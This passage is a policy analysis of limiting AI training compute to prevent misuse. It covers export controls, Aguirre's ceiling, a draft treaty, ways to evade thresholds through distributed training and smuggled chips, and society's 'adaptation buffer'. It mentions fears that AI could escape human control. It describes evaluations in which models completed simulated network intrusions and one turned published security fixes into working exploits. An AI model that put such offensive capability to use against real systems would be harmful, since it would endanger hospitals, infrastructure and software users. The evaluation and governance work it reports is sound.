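The same loophole has weakened US controls on China. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against this on 16 November 2026. A week later it restricted exports to seven companies in Southeast Asia. Lau and colleagues report both measures and describe a push in Congress to add chip restrictions to the yearly defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving Chinese users remote access to them.

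Policy has also moved in the other direction. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If each chip did only as much work as an H100, together they could provide enough computation to train Grok 4 about 22 times a year. Any plan to hold back open models through chip controls is subject to decisions like this, which depend on trade and diplomacy as much as on safety.

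A government can also control the export of a hosted model, as the US government did when it demanded that Anthropic stop serving Claude Fable 5 to foreign nationals. This limited who could use the model, but Anthropic remained free to train another.

Export controls have much less effect on published weights. US export rules generally exempt software and technical information that is freely available. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply.

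Congress or a future administration could remove the exemption and ban American developers from publishing certain weights, but the ban would not bind developers in China. Only China could restrict them directly, and its proposed export ban on AI tools for attacking infrastructure suggests that it might. The United States has to act against foreign open models before they are trained, by denying their developers chips. Khawam's case for export controls is most convincing here. Chip controls could still make it harder to run a model at scale once its weights are online, but sixteen rented chips are enough for one attacker.

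### A ceiling on training

None of the measures so far sets an upper limit on what a company may build. The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes such a limit in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AI that outperforms people at almost everything. The details are in the chapter *How to not build AGI* on the essay's website.

Aguirre would prohibit any model whose output depends on more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations in total. He would also limit how fast a model may run to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, the full nominal speed of about 100,000 H100s. He includes the speed limit because a model that runs very quickly, or in many copies at once, could be dangerous even if its training complied with the rules. Developers would have to report models above 10<sup>25</sup> total operations, or above 10<sup>18</sup> a second when running.

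This ceiling is twice the estimated training compute of Grok 4, so it would have allowed every model whose size is publicly known. But if the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, a training run would have reached 10<sup>27</sup> around the end of that year. The ceiling might already restrict the leading companies without affecting any of their existing products.

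Aguirre wants the chips to help with enforcement. Many phones already contain hardware that blocks unapproved software, and he thinks AI chips could use similar features. A chip could work only in an approved location or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would keep anyone from secretly assembling a giant cluster. It could also require a new digital permit after a certain number of operations, so that a regulator could stop a model by withholding the next permit. At the end of a training run, the chips could produce a cryptographic record of the code, data and compute used.

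The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would agree on the limits and create an international agency to supervise them, modeled on the one for nuclear energy. The agency could lower the ceiling if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous, which makes the plan more flexible than the FRONTIER Act.

Aguirre presents his proposal as minimally invasive because only a few major companies would face requirements. For the same reason, the ceiling would hardly affect a low-resourced attacker. Sixteen H100s running a downloaded model perform at most 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, about a sixtieth of the speed at which he wants reporting to begin. Training a model that helps someone make a weapon may take far fewer than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Aguirre acknowledges that a compute limit is unlikely to prevent AI that poses acute risks unless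 the limit is quite low.

He therefore adds licences that become stricter as models become more capable, and changes to the law on damages. Developers of systems that are highly capable, general and able to act on their own would be liable for harm even if they had not been careless. Victims could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. The liability rules may be the most useful part of the plan against misuse by individuals, because a company that could owe billions after an attack has a strong reason not to publish a dangerous model, whatever its training compute.

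### A treaty with a much lower limit

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute present a draft treaty that would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a ceiling a thousand times lower than Aguirre's. Developers would need approval for training between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and inspectors would monitor it. Anyone could train freely below 10<sup>22</sup>.

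Grok 4 is about 500 times over this limit, GPT-4 about 20 times, and OpenAI's larger published model five times. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train another like them. The purpose is to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Their main fear is that such an AI would escape human control and cause extinction, and they treat reduced misuse as an additional benefit.

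Exceeding a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations costs only about $1.4 million, so a government couldn't enforce it by watching a few famous companies. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The United States and China would lead a coalition to locate existing chips through sales records, power use, intelligence and inspections, and to track each new chip from the factory.

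Anyone who stayed within the chip limit would find it hard to break the ban on large training runs, because sixteen H100s would need about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The same chips would need only about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup>, however, so their owner could easily do a medium-sized run without asking for approval.

This is the first measure here that would directly restrict small groups that build models. A group that spent $300,000 on one training run would be well within the range that needs approval. If it rented the chips in a monitored data centre, inspectors could stop the run. An individual with $5,000 could still train any model they could afford.

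#### Limits on research

Even this treaty would fail within a few years if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use the slowest of the rates discussed earlier, at which the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. The number of chips that inspectors could safely ignore would have to fall at the same rate. Starting from sixteen, it would drop below one in the third year, and governments would soon have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong.

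They therefore want to restrict research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as ways of training one model on many scattered computers. They would exempt narrow, useful systems such as self-driving cars. They acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting chips alone would let AI advance through better algorithms.

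To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of secret research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough that checking compliance might be possible.

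In a follow-up, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) explains that enforcing a research ban depends on researchers needing compute to test their ideas and on experts being few enough to track. But AI systems will probably automate much of the research. A company, or eventually an individual, could then have AI agents look for better algorithms without hiring anyone whom governments could interview or who might disclose the work. A research ban is therefore easier to enforce today than it will be once AI agents are good at research.

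#### What the treaty needs from governments

Scher and colleagues say the political will for the treaty they propose doesn't exist. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the two countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. Countries that refused to join would face export controls and sanctions, and coalition members could also disrupt their AI projects. The proposal begins with transparency and confidence-building to make a start possible, then adds restrictions in stages.

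The treaty's effect on a potential attacker would depend heavily on its start date. It would not remove open models that people had already downloaded, but it would stop the attacker from getting better ones later. If today's open models can't help a novice cause mass harm and those of 2028 could, that would be an enormous benefit. If the dangerous model is already on the internet, the treaty would come too late to stop its misuse, though it might still serve its main purpose.

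### Eight chips per person

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* inspired the draft treaty, would set the chip limit even lower. On the book's website, they suggest making it illegal for an individual to own more than about eight H100s without monitoring. They also want to ban AI research. They take no pleasure in either idea and accept that something would be lost.

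They argue that setting the limit too low would only keep a few people from pursuing interesting projects, whereas setting it too high would kill everyone. They therefore see no reason to work out exactly how large a cluster can be before it becomes dangerous.

This reasoning supports caution, but it can't justify setting the limit at eight chips. It would equally support four, one or none, because each lower limit is safer and extinction outweighs any lost project. Anyone who chooses eight has to judge how likely a cluster of that size is to produce a catastrophe. Eight H100s can perform about 10<sup>23</sup> operations in a year, roughly what it now takes to match GPT-4 on benchmarks. Few people think a model like that could end the world, and an effective research ban would stop eight chips from achieving much more. Without the ban, the limit would need to keep falling.

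The limit would affect very few people. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that H100s cost at least $30,000 each, or $270,000 for nine, so an individual with $5,000 couldn't buy even one. A small group could only just afford to break the rule, by spending almost all its money on chips.

It would have more effect on running large models in private than on training them. Eight H100s don't have enough memory for the largest open models, so their owner would have to compress the model or use a smaller one. An attacker who wanted the full version could still rent chips in a monitored data centre, but would have to hide the purpose from its monitors.

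## Whether a limit on training compute keeps working

The first half of premise 6 is that a limit on training compute can last. A limit stops working when developers can build a dangerous model without exceeding it, or can exceed it without anyone noticing. Both get easier with time, so the useful questions are how long a limit would work and what governments would have to do to keep it working longer.

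### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes two things an AI policy can aim at. A *frontier target* is whatever the most advanced models are at the time. A government might choose one to learn how fast the leading companies are progressing, or to reduce the number of countries that own world-class clusters. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. A frontier target always involves few developers because the best model of the day gets more expensive every year, whereas any fixed capability gets cheaper, so more people can reach it over time.

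Stopping individuals from misusing AI means keeping a fixed level of capability out of their reach. Toner illustrates the problem by changing the comparison with uranium so that a small nuclear weapon needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

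A limit on training compute also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous capability first becomes possible with 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and governments ban training runs above a much lower limit. If everyone obeys, the ban prevents the capability until better algorithms make it possible within the limit. The table shows how long that takes, calculated in the same way as the wait for a small group with eight rented chips.

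| Limit (FLOP) | 3× a year | 10× | 60× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.5 years | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 3.6 years | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.7 years | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Making the limit a hundred times stricter adds about four years at the slowest rate and about one year at the fastest. The slower rates are probably more realistic here, because the fastest ones include gains made by learning from stronger models, which nobody could legally train under a ban.

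A fixed limit eventually fails to prevent the capability. A government could instead lower the limit as fast as better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training, but the limit would eventually apply to almost everybody. If it started at 10<sup>26</sup> and algorithms improved tenfold a year, it would reach 10<sup>22</sup> after four years. A training run of that size costs about $14,000 in rented chips, so the rule would already restrict students and hobbyists. A year later it would restrict anyone with $1,400 to spend on training. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the limit would take a little over eight years to reach 10<sup>22</sup>.

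A fixed threshold also covers more companies as the frontier advances. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators with that much paperwork will want to raise their thresholds, and Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its own to 10<sup>26</sup>. Raising the threshold makes sense if the rule is meant to cover only frontier models, but it weakens a rule meant to prevent misuse, because the models it no longer covers are no less dangerous than before.

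### Hooker's critique of compute thresholds

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that training compute was never a good measure of risk. Aya 23, a model with 8 billion weights, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best average score for models with up to 13 billion weights rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. A threshold also treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky, even if only one has had any safety training.

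Hooker adds that no government has explained why it chose 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup>. A US executive order, since revoked, set a more specific threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it worked poorly. At least one model exceeded it sixfold without seeming clearly more dangerous than its predecessors, and a developer could avoid the rule by keeping biological data to less than half of the training data.

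She proposes a threshold that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and an index that combines several measures of risk. The threshold would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would again target only the frontier. A model that was average in 2029 would be exempt even if it could do everything that had worried regulators in 2026. The index would handle this better if it included tests for dangerous abilities, but regulators could calculate it only after a model had been trained.

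Defenders of thresholds make more modest claims than Hooker's criticism might suggest. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call them "one tool among many" and want regulators to update them and combine them with tests of what models can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so regulators can use a threshold to decide which models to examine.

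That is a good defence of using thresholds to choose which models to test. If the threshold is slightly wrong, a company does some unnecessary paperwork or a regulator looks at a model late. A ban needs a much more accurate number, because it forbids useful models if the limit is too low and permits dangerous ones if the limit is too high. Hooker's evidence that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale is therefore a stronger objection to Aguirre's ceiling or the draft treaty than to the reporting duties in existing laws.

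### Which failures governments could reverse

Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He calls five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible. These are the ones that matter most for a limit on training.

| Development | Reversing it |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms make training cheaper | Almost impossible |
| New kinds of AI appear, or models gain ability by running longer | Almost impossible |
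| Someone releases a dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Developers learn to train across many small clusters | Difficult |
| AI chips spread to places nobody is tracking | Difficult |
| Limits on research fail | Difficult |
| States refuse international inspections | Reversible |

In general, governments can change their policies and may be able to recover hardware, but they can't make people forget an algorithm or erase every copy of a file that thousands have downloaded. A reversible failure can also lead to an irreversible one. For example, a state that turns inspectors away this year might admit them next year, but by then one of its companies may have trained and published a dangerous model.

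Barnett also warns that nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips would be too many, or how cheap training can get before control becomes impossible. He concludes that governments should act early. This is reasonable for preparations with small downsides, such as tracking chips. It is a weaker argument for an immediate ban, because the same uncertainty means that control may already be impossible, in which case a ban would have large downsides and little benefit.

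### Training across many small clusters

During training, the chips in a data centre constantly exchange results over connections thousands of times faster than home broadband, which is why frontier training has happened in a few large, visible buildings. Newer methods need much less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites compress, exchange and average their changes. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls training "distributed" when it is spread over several clusters, and calls projects "decentralised" when community members contribute the computing power.

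In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates what it would cost a well-funded developer to exceed three thresholds in secret. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty he is testing. In his model, every site stays within the treaty's allowance of sixteen H100s or their equivalent and has an ordinary internet connection.

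| Threshold exceeded (FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary training that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> (draft treaty) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>25</sup> (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 10<sup>26</sup> (California) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The last column shows how inefficient this becomes at scale. The copies of the model diverge between averaging steps, and each site has so little memory that the developer has to train a smaller model for longer than is sensible. A developer who spent $3.8 billion this way would get a model about as good as one from a well-planned training run the size of GPT-4's, which costs roughly $29 million in rented chips.

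Rahman's figures are more reliable for the treaty's threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations than for the 10<sup>26</sup> in California's law. The largest published training run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, which is about half the treaty's threshold and about 1/200 of California's.

Rahman allows the developer up to two years, and his reason reveals an awkward side effect of a successful treaty. A long training run is wasteful if a rival can start later with better chips, better algorithms and more money, and still finish first. He expresses the longest worthwhile run as:

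*T* = 1 / (*g<sub>H</sub>* + *g<sub>S</sub>* + *g<sub>I</sub>*)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and investment. At today's rates, *T* is about four and a half months. If a treaty slowed growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment, *T* would be about two years. The treaty would therefore make long secret runs worthwhile, but it would also give inspectors and informants more time to discover them.

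No low-resourced actor could do any of this, since even the cheapest case costs five times the small group's budget. The danger to the public is that a company or state would train a model in secret and individuals would then get hold of it. But a developer that trained a model in secret would have a strong reason not to publish it, because publication would be evidence of the offence. Distributed training is therefore a bigger problem for a treaty meant to stop superintelligence than for a policy against misuse by individuals, because a secret model could defeat the treaty even if it were never published.

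Some obvious countermeasures don't help much. Rahman thinks that monitoring internet traffic would rarely identify a training run, and that capping everyone's bandwidth would be an extreme burden on the public. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ramiah et al., 2025) concludes that limits on how chips connect to each other will become less useful as distributed training improves.

Rahman prefers a registry of chips that can prove their location, short-notice inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. He would also require registration of any cluster with more memory than sixteen H100s, which he estimates would force an evader to use about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. More sites need more staff, any of whom might report the project. He expects whistleblower programmes to work well against private organisations but poorly against states. A state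 could also afford the inefficiency of spreading training across sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of splitting 100,000 H100s between 20 data centres, and says a government determined to cheat could easily bear a 30% increase in cost.

### Running a model for longer

A limit on training compute depends on the assumption that training determines what a model can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that a model trained below the limit might match one above it if the user spends more compute on each answer. Regulators could try to count this extra compute too, but the total would depend on what each user did with the model, which the developer can't know during training.

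Ord explains that the gains from running a model for longer level off unless researchers find better ways to use the compute, so someone who ran a model like GPT-4 with 100,000 times as much compute might waste most of it. Hooker cites an estimate that techniques applied after training give gains of 5 to 20 times. If those gains are equivalent to 5 to 20 times as much training compute, and algorithms improve tenfold a year, a limit would stop working eight to sixteen months sooner. Giving a model search tools or long documents to read can also make it much more capable with little or no extra training compute.

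An individual would benefit less than a company. Suppose an open model running on sixteen rented H100s normally answers a question in one minute. With $5,000, an individual could give only about nine questions a thousand times as much compute each. Nine very good answers might be enough for someone who needs one missing fact, but not for someone who needs help throughout months of laboratory work. Barnett notes that if dangerous results took a lot of running time, they might be possible only on large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor.

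### Small models that learn from large ones

Ansari describes another loophole, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified. A developer could train a very large model, never release it, and use its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below the threshold. A rule that applied only to released models wouldn't stop this. A ban on training models above the threshold would, because training the large model would itself be illegal. But a ban can't remove the large models that already exist, and anyone could still use the ones with published weights to train smaller models.

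*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), a RAND paper, uses benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models to measure how quickly small ones are catching up. The model size needed to average 35% on six tests fell about tenfold in a year. The paper also uses past cases to estimate the hardware needed for campaigns of disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and similar abuses, and estimates that nearly all could run on consumer-grade hardware.

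Puri's results are more useful as a warning about lowering a compute limit too far than as evidence that small models can help anyone cause mass death. He compared the campaigns with ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, filtering spam and transcribing customers' calls, all of which took more compute. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore stop that work too. The results don't show that small models can help kill large numbers of people, because the campaigns involve only fraud and propaganda, and Puri accepts that developers may have tuned their models to do well on the tests. If a small model ever became dangerous enough to help with a weapon, governments would face the same problem with much more at stake.

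### Untracked chips

A limit can also fail because people have chips that inspectors don't know about. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a smuggling network that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. The network used false shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, which could exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than a week.

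Barnett stresses that the absolute number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. Most AI computing power is in a few large data centres, which makes tracking easier, but governments could locate 99% of it and still miss enough for a large training run. Governments might also add to the problem by stockpiling chips before a ban or refusing to let foreigners into military data centres.

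New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Barnett wants them to work only if they can prove their location. He also wants governments to limit direct sales to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. These measures wouldn't affect chips already sold, most of which can't be upgraded with the necessary features. Those chips will matter less as they wear out and newer ones outperform them, but that takes years. Meanwhile, better algorithms will make each old chip more useful.

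### Developers outside the rule

The most direct way a compute limit could fail to prevent misuse by individuals is for a developer in another country to train a dangerous model legally and publish it, which requires no secret clusters or smuggled chips. Gomes argues that no single country can contain open models by restricting them. He cites R1, a reasoning model published in January 2025 by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which claimed that the model rivaled the leading closed systems despite US export controls.

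If the United States alone limited training, Chinese open models might therefore pass the American limit within months. The limit might slow them somewhat by depriving them of stronger models to learn from, but it would not stop them.

### What it would take to keep a limit working

Governments could respond to most of these failures, but doing so would affect more people than the original limit did. When training gets cheaper or spreads over small clusters, the simplest response is to lower both the limit and the number of chips a person may own without being monitored. Barnett accepts that this makes tracking harder and more intrusive.

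Moving chips into monitored data centres would make a low limit easier to enforce, but owners would have to give up their hardware, and monitors would need to know something about what every customer was doing. Ansari sees an unavoidable conflict between perfect privacy and perfect verification. He also expects many countries to object to chips that a foreign government could switch off. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, rival states that didn't trust the monitoring at all could power down their chips and let each other's inspectors check. That would also stop existing models from running on those chips, which would remove most of the economic benefit a treaty is supposed to preserve.

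Neither measure slows the improvement of algorithms. Barnett therefore thinks governments would need some limits on research, like those in the draft treaty, to restrain AI for more than "a few months". Limits on research would be the most intrusive response, because they restrict what people may investigate and publish, whereas the others restrict equipment. They would also be hard to enforce, because researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and states that run secret AI programmes would be reluctant to let inspectors talk to the people working on them.

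All these measures depend on an agreement between the United States and China. Barnett considers an agreement possible because the two countries dominate AI development and world politics, and each could bring in its allies. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But an AI agreement would become harder if more countries could train frontier models, and a war between the two powers could make it impossible. Inspectors would also have to work for years without chips that measure their own use.

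Ansari cites Mueller's sceptical argument that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so controlling it would mean controlling computing infrastructure in general. This overstates the reach of a limit that applies only to the largest training runs, since most computers could never usefully contribute to them, but it would be accurate if the limit has to keep falling for a decade.

### How much time a limit might gain

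A limit in one country would probably delay dangerous models by months, since developers elsewhere could keep training larger ones. If the United States and China both enforced a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but didn't restrict research, they might delay the dangerous model in the earlier example by about three to six years, assuming algorithms became three to ten times more efficient each year.

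The gain is much larger if restrictions on research are effective. Rahman assumes that software would improve by 50% a year under the treaty. At that rate, it would take about 15 years before the same model could be trained with fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and about four years before it could be trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>. Slowing research would therefore make almost as much difference as lowering the limit a hundredfold.

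These figures all depend on the guess that the dangerous capability needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If it needs a tenth as many, the 15 years become about 10.

When Toner questions people who favour limits, she finds that many expect AI to advance so quickly that the restrictions would matter only for a short time. In practice they want to delay the open release of new capabilities by a year or two, or to give defenders a head start. Toner supports that kind of delay. She objects to presenting it as an indefinite campaign against terrorists, because that sounds draconian and unworkable and because many of its advocates are at least as worried that AI itself will escape human control.

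Toner says her argument about misuse doesn't apply to that second worry, because society has no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people. But a limit meant to prevent such machines faces the same falling costs, since the ability to escape control is also a fixed capability. This is why Barnett wants to restrict research as well as chips, and why the draft treaty would restrict both. On the figures above, though, even a well-enforced treaty might not last the decades that safety research could take, according to both.

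A policy against misuse does not have to delay attackers for as long if society can use the delay to prepare. Two years would be enough to fix many known weaknesses in hospital computers or to build up stocks of protective equipment, and an attacker could then do less harm with the same model. Without that work, the delay would only postpone an attack.

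## Defence and adaptation as alternatives, and the costs of restriction

The second half of premise 6 is that limiting training costs less than the alternatives. Barnett judges a limit "far less costly", but compares it only with containing dangerous models afterwards. Governments could also make attacks harder to carry out, easier to stop or less harmful, whatever models people have.

Much of the spending on this defence would be necessary anyway, because natural epidemics, criminal hackers and the open models that people have already downloaded would remain even if nobody trained another frontier model. The cost of limiting training would therefore come on top of the cost of defence, and supporters of a limit have to show that it adds enough protection to justify the extra cost.

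### Points at which society can intervene

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a model to a disaster into five stages. A developer creates a capability (*development*), people gain access to it (*diffusion*), someone uses it in a way that could cause harm (*use*), that use causes harm (*initial harm*), and wider damage follows (*impact*). Limits on training affect development, while rules about hosting and publishing affect diffusion. *Adaptation* covers the later stages, and means reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion.

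For example, a criminal might use a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving access to secret files. The company could make its employees' contact details harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues call *avoidance* because it makes the misuse less likely. It could train staff to recognise such emails and let very few of them open the files, which is *defence*. If the criminal still gets in, false documents planted among the real ones would make the stolen material less useful, which is *remedy*.

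The table applies this to cyber and biological attacks. The cyber examples come from Bernardi and colleagues. Most of the biological ones are measures Toner suggests, sorted here into the same three types.

| Type of measure | Attack on critical infrastructure | Deliberate epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to prosecute attackers across borders; better detection of intruders | Screening orders for synthetic DNA; tracking dangerous materials |
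| Defence | AI tools that find and fix weaknesses; sharing information about threats | Vaccines that work against many strains, given in advance |
| Remedy | Spare capacity, rapid repair plans, compensation | Outbreak monitoring, stocks of protective equipment, fast vaccine production |

Such measures can together lower the risk even if each is unreliable. In the earlier example, a million potential attackers produced a yearly risk of 9.5%. If avoidance halved the number of attempts and defence halved their chance of success, the risk would fall to about 2.5%. But if better models then quadrupled the number of people capable of an attack, it would return to 9.5%. Defences have to keep improving as long as the number of potential attackers keeps growing.

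Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement controls on AI, not replace them, much as flood defences complement cuts in carbon emissions. They expect society to need adaptation more as training gets cheaper and controls become less practical.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

Adaptation takes time, and Toner argues that society usually has some, because a new capability appears first in a few private models and becomes widely available later. She calls this interval the *adaptation buffer*, during which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do.

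A government can lengthen the buffer by ending it later or starting it earlier. Keeping the strongest new models private for a while delays the end, and Toner supports this. Better forecasting brings the start forward, because defenders can begin work before anyone has built the model. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving meaningful help. The Boston trial found little sign of such help that summer, so she may have been early. That mistake would do little harm, since protective equipment bought a year early is still useful.

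Most of the defences she suggests don't require AI. They include teaching the operators of power and water systems what to expect and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers her lists only as a sketch.

Toner accepts that this might fail. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. Infrastructure operators might also be very hard to reform. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, she wouldn't "particularly like our chances".

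### A buffer that began in April 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimated that open models were then four to seven months behind closed ones, which suggested that an open equivalent would appear between August and November. However, AISI warned against treating its estimate as a prediction about this particular jump in ability.

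A candidate appeared slightly early, when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). A few days earlier, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) had reported that the model completed the same attack in one of ten attempts.

Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten attempts. The difference between it and Kimi K3 could be chance, since a model with a 30% success rate has about a 15% chance of succeeding at most once in ten attempts. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so reaching step 17 probably means doing less than half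 the work. The testers also gave Kimi K3 its initial access to the network.

Kimi K3 is expensive to run by the standards of open models. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, more than sixteen H100s can hold. Three rented machines with eight H100s each would be enough and would cost $48 an hour in total, so an individual with $5,000 could use the model privately for about 100 hours.

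A stronger candidate, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, followed in August. Z.ai announced that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, compare the published model to Mythos Preview because GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on software without help. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases Epoch AI's longer estimate of the lag on GLM-5.3's scores. That estimate would instead put the model level with closed models from before Mythos Preview.

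So an open model probably now matches Mythos Preview at the narrower skill of building attacks on software, after a buffer of less than five months. It is less clear that any open model matches it at attacking a whole network.

#### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software within a few months. Someone still has to write a fix for each weakness, and users have to install it.

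Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox fixes that the browser's maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent releases, using about $1,000 of compute, which an individual could afford. Firefox's maker could respond by shortening the delay between publishing fixes and delivering them.

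Many organisations take much longer to install security fixes. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England two months after Microsoft released a fix for the weakness it exploited. A buffer of four to seven months may be long enough for a large software company, but it is very short for a hospital with old machines and no security staff.

The consequences of GLM-5.3's release are still unclear. In early October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. A flood of critical security disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it works with software,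 and he now doubts that "fine" is the right word for that. He takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. That may be true, but tired responders will have less capacity for the next problem. Two months without a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety, because attackers need time to learn what a new tool can do.

Another buffer has already begun to weaken. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. Unlike the earlier simulation, this one had no planted route for an attacker. The newer model's median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), so $5,000 would pay for about thirty runs.

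The conditions favoured the models. Their safeguards were off, nobody was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than the testers had intended. Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. His agency still advises organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

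If open models again take four to seven months to catch up, they will be able to do this between April and July 2027, or sooner if the buffer began when OpenAI first built GPT-6 Astra. Many organisations will still be fixing the weaknesses that models found in 2026. This is a mild version of the overlap between threats that worries Toner.

### Why biology may be harder to defend

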